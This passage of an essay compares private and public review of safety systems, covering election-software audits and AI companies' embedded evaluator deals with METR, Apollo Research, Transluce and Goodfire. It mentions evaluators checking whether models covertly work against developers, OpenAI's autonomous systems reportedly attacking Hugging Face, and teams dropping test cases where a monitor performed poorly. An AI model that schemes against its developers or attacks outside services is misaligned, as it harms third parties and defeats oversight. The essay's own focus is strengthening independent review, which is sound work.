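Reading only about publicly exposed failures can make private review seem to fail far more often than it does. Suppose 200 products go through private review and the reviewers catch every serious flaw in 180 of them. Outsiders later expose missed flaws in four of the other 20. Someone who reads only about those four might conclude that private review always fails, when it failed for 10% of the products.

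The selection can also hide failures. In a longer 2020 paper, also called *How not to prove your election outcome*, Haines, Lewis and colleagues found one of the Swiss weaknesses in a system that New South Wales had used for a state election. Many other countries buy voting software from the same company without publishing the code, and the researchers could not tell whether those systems had the same problems. In the example above, 16 of the 20 failures would still be unknown.

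Public code also has undiscovered flaws. When the same researchers looked at other vote-mixing software, they found that unverifiable starting values were fairly common. Making the software available for inspection had evidently not been enough to get the problem fixed.

California's review is less affected by this kind of selection, because the state set out to examine every electronic voting system certified for use there, before anyone knew what the reviewers would find. All three systems that the attack teams tested failed. A similar study of AI safety tools could list privately reviewed and public tools in advance, give the same independent team full access to each, and count the serious flaws that earlier reviews had missed.

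## Private review of safety systems at AI companies

AI companies also show outsiders safety material that the public can't see. OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased models since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let reviewers work inside their companies. These reviews usually cover a model or a company's practices, a much bigger job than checking one monitor, but they are the closest thing AI safety has to an established practice of reviewer-only release.

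### OpenAI's terms in 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers signed non-disclosure agreements and needed written approval before publishing their results. OpenAI said it was checking for confidential information and factual mistakes, but the extracts don't limit refusals to those grounds. They also define confidential information broadly enough to include the testers' own results from unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself, so a tester needed permission even to tell readers what restrictions it had worked under. The extracts are only examples, and some testers may have negotiated better terms.

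Testers could try early versions of a model and versions with fewer safeguards. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI offered all testers compensation, as money or free use of its models, though some declined it. The company stated that no payment depended on the result.

The reviewers did influence OpenAI's work. For the launch of gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download, OpenAI trained a model to be dangerous in order to estimate the harm a malicious user might do. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess the method instead. They recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A team with a private repository could easily do the same. The rejected recommendations would show readers where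 the team and its reviewers disagreed, usually without exposing any code.

### Fuller versions of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain how much danger it thinks its models pose, and why. It removes some passages from the public versions and lets certain outside reviewers read fuller ones. One of these reviewers is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models.

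METR (2026) reviewed the section on the risk that a model could automate AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on this private evidence. It published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed.

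In April 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to the abilities of its models. The revision formalized when outsiders can review the company's internal risk reports and gave its independent governance body a bigger role in the process, according to the briefing site Signal and Syntax. This could weaken management's control over reviews of its own work, but only if that body has a real say in choosing the reviewers.

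A later report shows what reviewers can add by reading the private version. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

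The public statement said only that the figure was less than 2. This was true, since the actual figure was 1.97, but a reader could just as easily have assumed it was 1.2. Exposing this problem took someone who had read both versions and was free to describe the difference, because rerunning the code would not have revealed it.

### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members. According to a Japanese report on the announcement by Akinai (2026), Anthropic gave them company equipment and workspace, and they can use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk-assessment staff can.

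Unlike earlier outside testers, embedded evaluators can follow the work as it happens. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic describes them as people who watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to employees.

METR will publish its risk assessments, and Boero (2026) emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

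Anthropic chose all of these evaluators. It also set out its expectations for them, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture fits these expectations badly. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic has acknowledged the problem, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture has a second conflict of interest because it also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and doubts about the safety of leading models could hurt that business.

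### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" too. The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower and cover four organizations, each with its own subject. The table draws on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

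| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see or run |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
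| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it analyzes with its own software |

Transluce has published the most detailed terms. Its staff start in early December and have six weeks. They can run some of their own tests and ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and workspace. If the two disagree over access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

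OpenAI reads Transluce's report before publication and may request redactions of non-public information. In general, it may also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions significantly affected its conclusions, and it plans to list which requests for access OpenAI granted and refused. Apollo Research negotiated similar rights to explain the limits of its work, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". This is a big improvement on the 2025 extracts, under which the contract terms themselves were confidential.

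The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff will examine at least one such model. If they find that it is deceptive, they can tell the board's safety committee, which receives the full report, but they can't tell the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. The public therefore won't see findings about the stage when outside warnings could matter most.

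Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may report the refusal.

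Some researchers thought these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo Research, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem in confidence would probably stay silent. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such programs exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce warns in its own announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

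Even limited access can change what a company does. In a 2026 examination, METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI has since extended the monitoring's coverage.

### What the auditing proposal would require

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for outside audits, is a useful standard for judging these arrangements. Some of its dozens of authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and may perform such audits themselves. This is a reason to read its case for more auditing with some caution, although it sets strict requirements for auditors.

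Under the proposal, auditors would have access to model internals, training processes, staff, and the company's records of computing use and governance. If some material is too sensitive for the whole team, a few auditors could read it on the company's premises under a stricter agreement, or an AI system could summarize it for them. Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's.

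Reviewers would examine the whole company because a system can be unsafe even when each part works. A reviewer who checks only the monitor might confirm that it catches 94% of harmful actions without learning that nobody is on duty at night to respond to its alarms.

Under the proposal, each audit conclusion would list the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically if they changed. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance, return after major releases or incidents, and use automated checks for settings that can change from day to day. Neither Transluce's six-week review nor Apollo Research's four-month review provides this kind of ongoing review, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

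The proposal's lowest level of assurance matches the best practice of early 2026. The proposal recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies and describes the top two as not yet feasible. Transluce's pilot is about as long as a review at the lowest level. Apollo Research will stay long enough for a second-level review, but its four questions are much narrower than the company-wide assessment that level requires. METR's access at Anthropic probably comes closest to the second level.

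The demands for auditor independence are the furthest from current practice. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it had audited. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for lenient reviewers. A nonprofit body with government-approved standards would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but each of its assessors works under separate terms, and no outside body supervises them.

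### Why companies withhold the evidence

Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because malicious people could use it and because some of it, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A third reason came up in November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major result of its deeper access.

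Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from AI doing research and development. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could accelerate other AI developers.

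METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

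Redactions don't always remove this much. In early 2026 METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. It is therefore hard to predict from the contract alone whether a company's right to redact will have little effect on a report or remove most of its evidence.

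After the November redactions, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted report, and the company refused on December 4. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company is still assessing.

The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial sensitivity may justify keeping material from the public but doesn't rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

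Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is stronger than Byrne acknowledges. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could intensify the race that Anthropic wants to slow down, and Anthropic could lose a commercial advantage. Outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered. But Byrne is right that this is mainly an argument against publication. It applies less to showing the evidence privately to a committee of politicians, who don't build AI models.

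The risk of a leak remains. If 20 politicians and officials read the report and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it (the illustrative figure used earlier), the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. A company might reasonably think that too high for its most valuable secrets. Letting a few committee members and a technical adviser read the report at Anthropic's office, without taking copies, would reduce the risk and still give Parliament a second opinion.

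### Can a chosen reviewer replace open scrutiny?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would generally have to withdraw from the audit.

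Such ties make it harder for outsiders to rely on METR's conclusions when most of the evidence is secret. They don't prove that its judgments are biased, and METR deserves credit for disclosing them. Part of the problem is that people who understand the most advanced AI systems well enough to review them often know the people who build them.

Goodfire's position at OpenAI raises a different concern. Its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a point in Goodfire's favor, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might one day buy it.

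Gyges's argument about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't send its supervisors away. METR also has nothing like the power California used to restrict voting machines after its review. It can only publish its findings, and Anthropic can redact them.

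Publishing the November assessment was still useful because it gave the public and Parliament a serious finding that they might not otherwise have had from an outside source. It was a fairly easy test of METR's independence, though, since Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions. A finding that Anthropic disputed, such as evidence that it had broken one of its own safety commitments, would be a harder test.

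Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's access that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. Private review most clearly lacks repeatability. When Olszewski and colleagues tested published security code, anyone who doubted their count could try the same programs, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the November assessment.

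Mowshowitz's view of the OpenAI program seems about right. He welcomes it because the partners are credible, the investigations are valuable and nobody forced OpenAI to allow them, but he thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Private review of this kind gives the public more than silence would. It becomes harmful if a company uses it as a reason to publish less, and Transluce itself warns that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of transparency and oversight.

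### Continuing access and a single look at a repository

A reviewer with access to a private repository sees the files the team chose to include, usually in one version, while a reviewer inside the company can also see how those files were produced. If the team dropped test actions on which its monitor did poorly, as in the earlier example, an outside reviewer who receives only the remaining actions can't tell. A reviewer who was present during the tests, or who can search the records of every run, has a good chance of noticing.

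A single inspection can also miss a temporary change. Suppose the company loosens the monitor's alarm threshold for ten consecutive days during a busy period and then restores it. A reviewer who inspects the live system on one random day that year has a 2.7% chance of choosing one of those ten, while a reviewer who checks every Monday is certain to see the change. Continuing access therefore doesn't have to be constant, and an automated weekly check would catch many changes with little effort.

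Apollo Research makes a similar argument about OpenAI's autonomous systems, which attacked Hugging Face in 2026. It says tests of the final model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. An embedded reviewer would have had the opportunity to catch it, but might still have missed it.

A one-time review also has advantages. The reviewer can be a stranger who never needs to work with the team again and so has less reason to be polite. A second reviewer can open the same commit and check the first one's work, whereas nobody can return to a conversation or training run that an embedded reviewer observed months earlier. Embedded reviewers could partly solve this by recording the exact version of everything they test and leaving a frozen copy with an outside host.

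The kind of review a team can get will often depend on how much time reviewers can give. Apollo Research plans to have six people work at OpenAI for four months, which is about 3,800 hours at 160 hours per person per month. The panel proposed for NeurIPS would spend 40 to 60 hours on a paper. A small team with one monitor is unlikely to attract reviewers for months, so it will probably have to rely on a short review of its repository. It could still give the reviewers logs of every test it ran, including tests it left out of the paper, and invite them back whenever the monitor changes.
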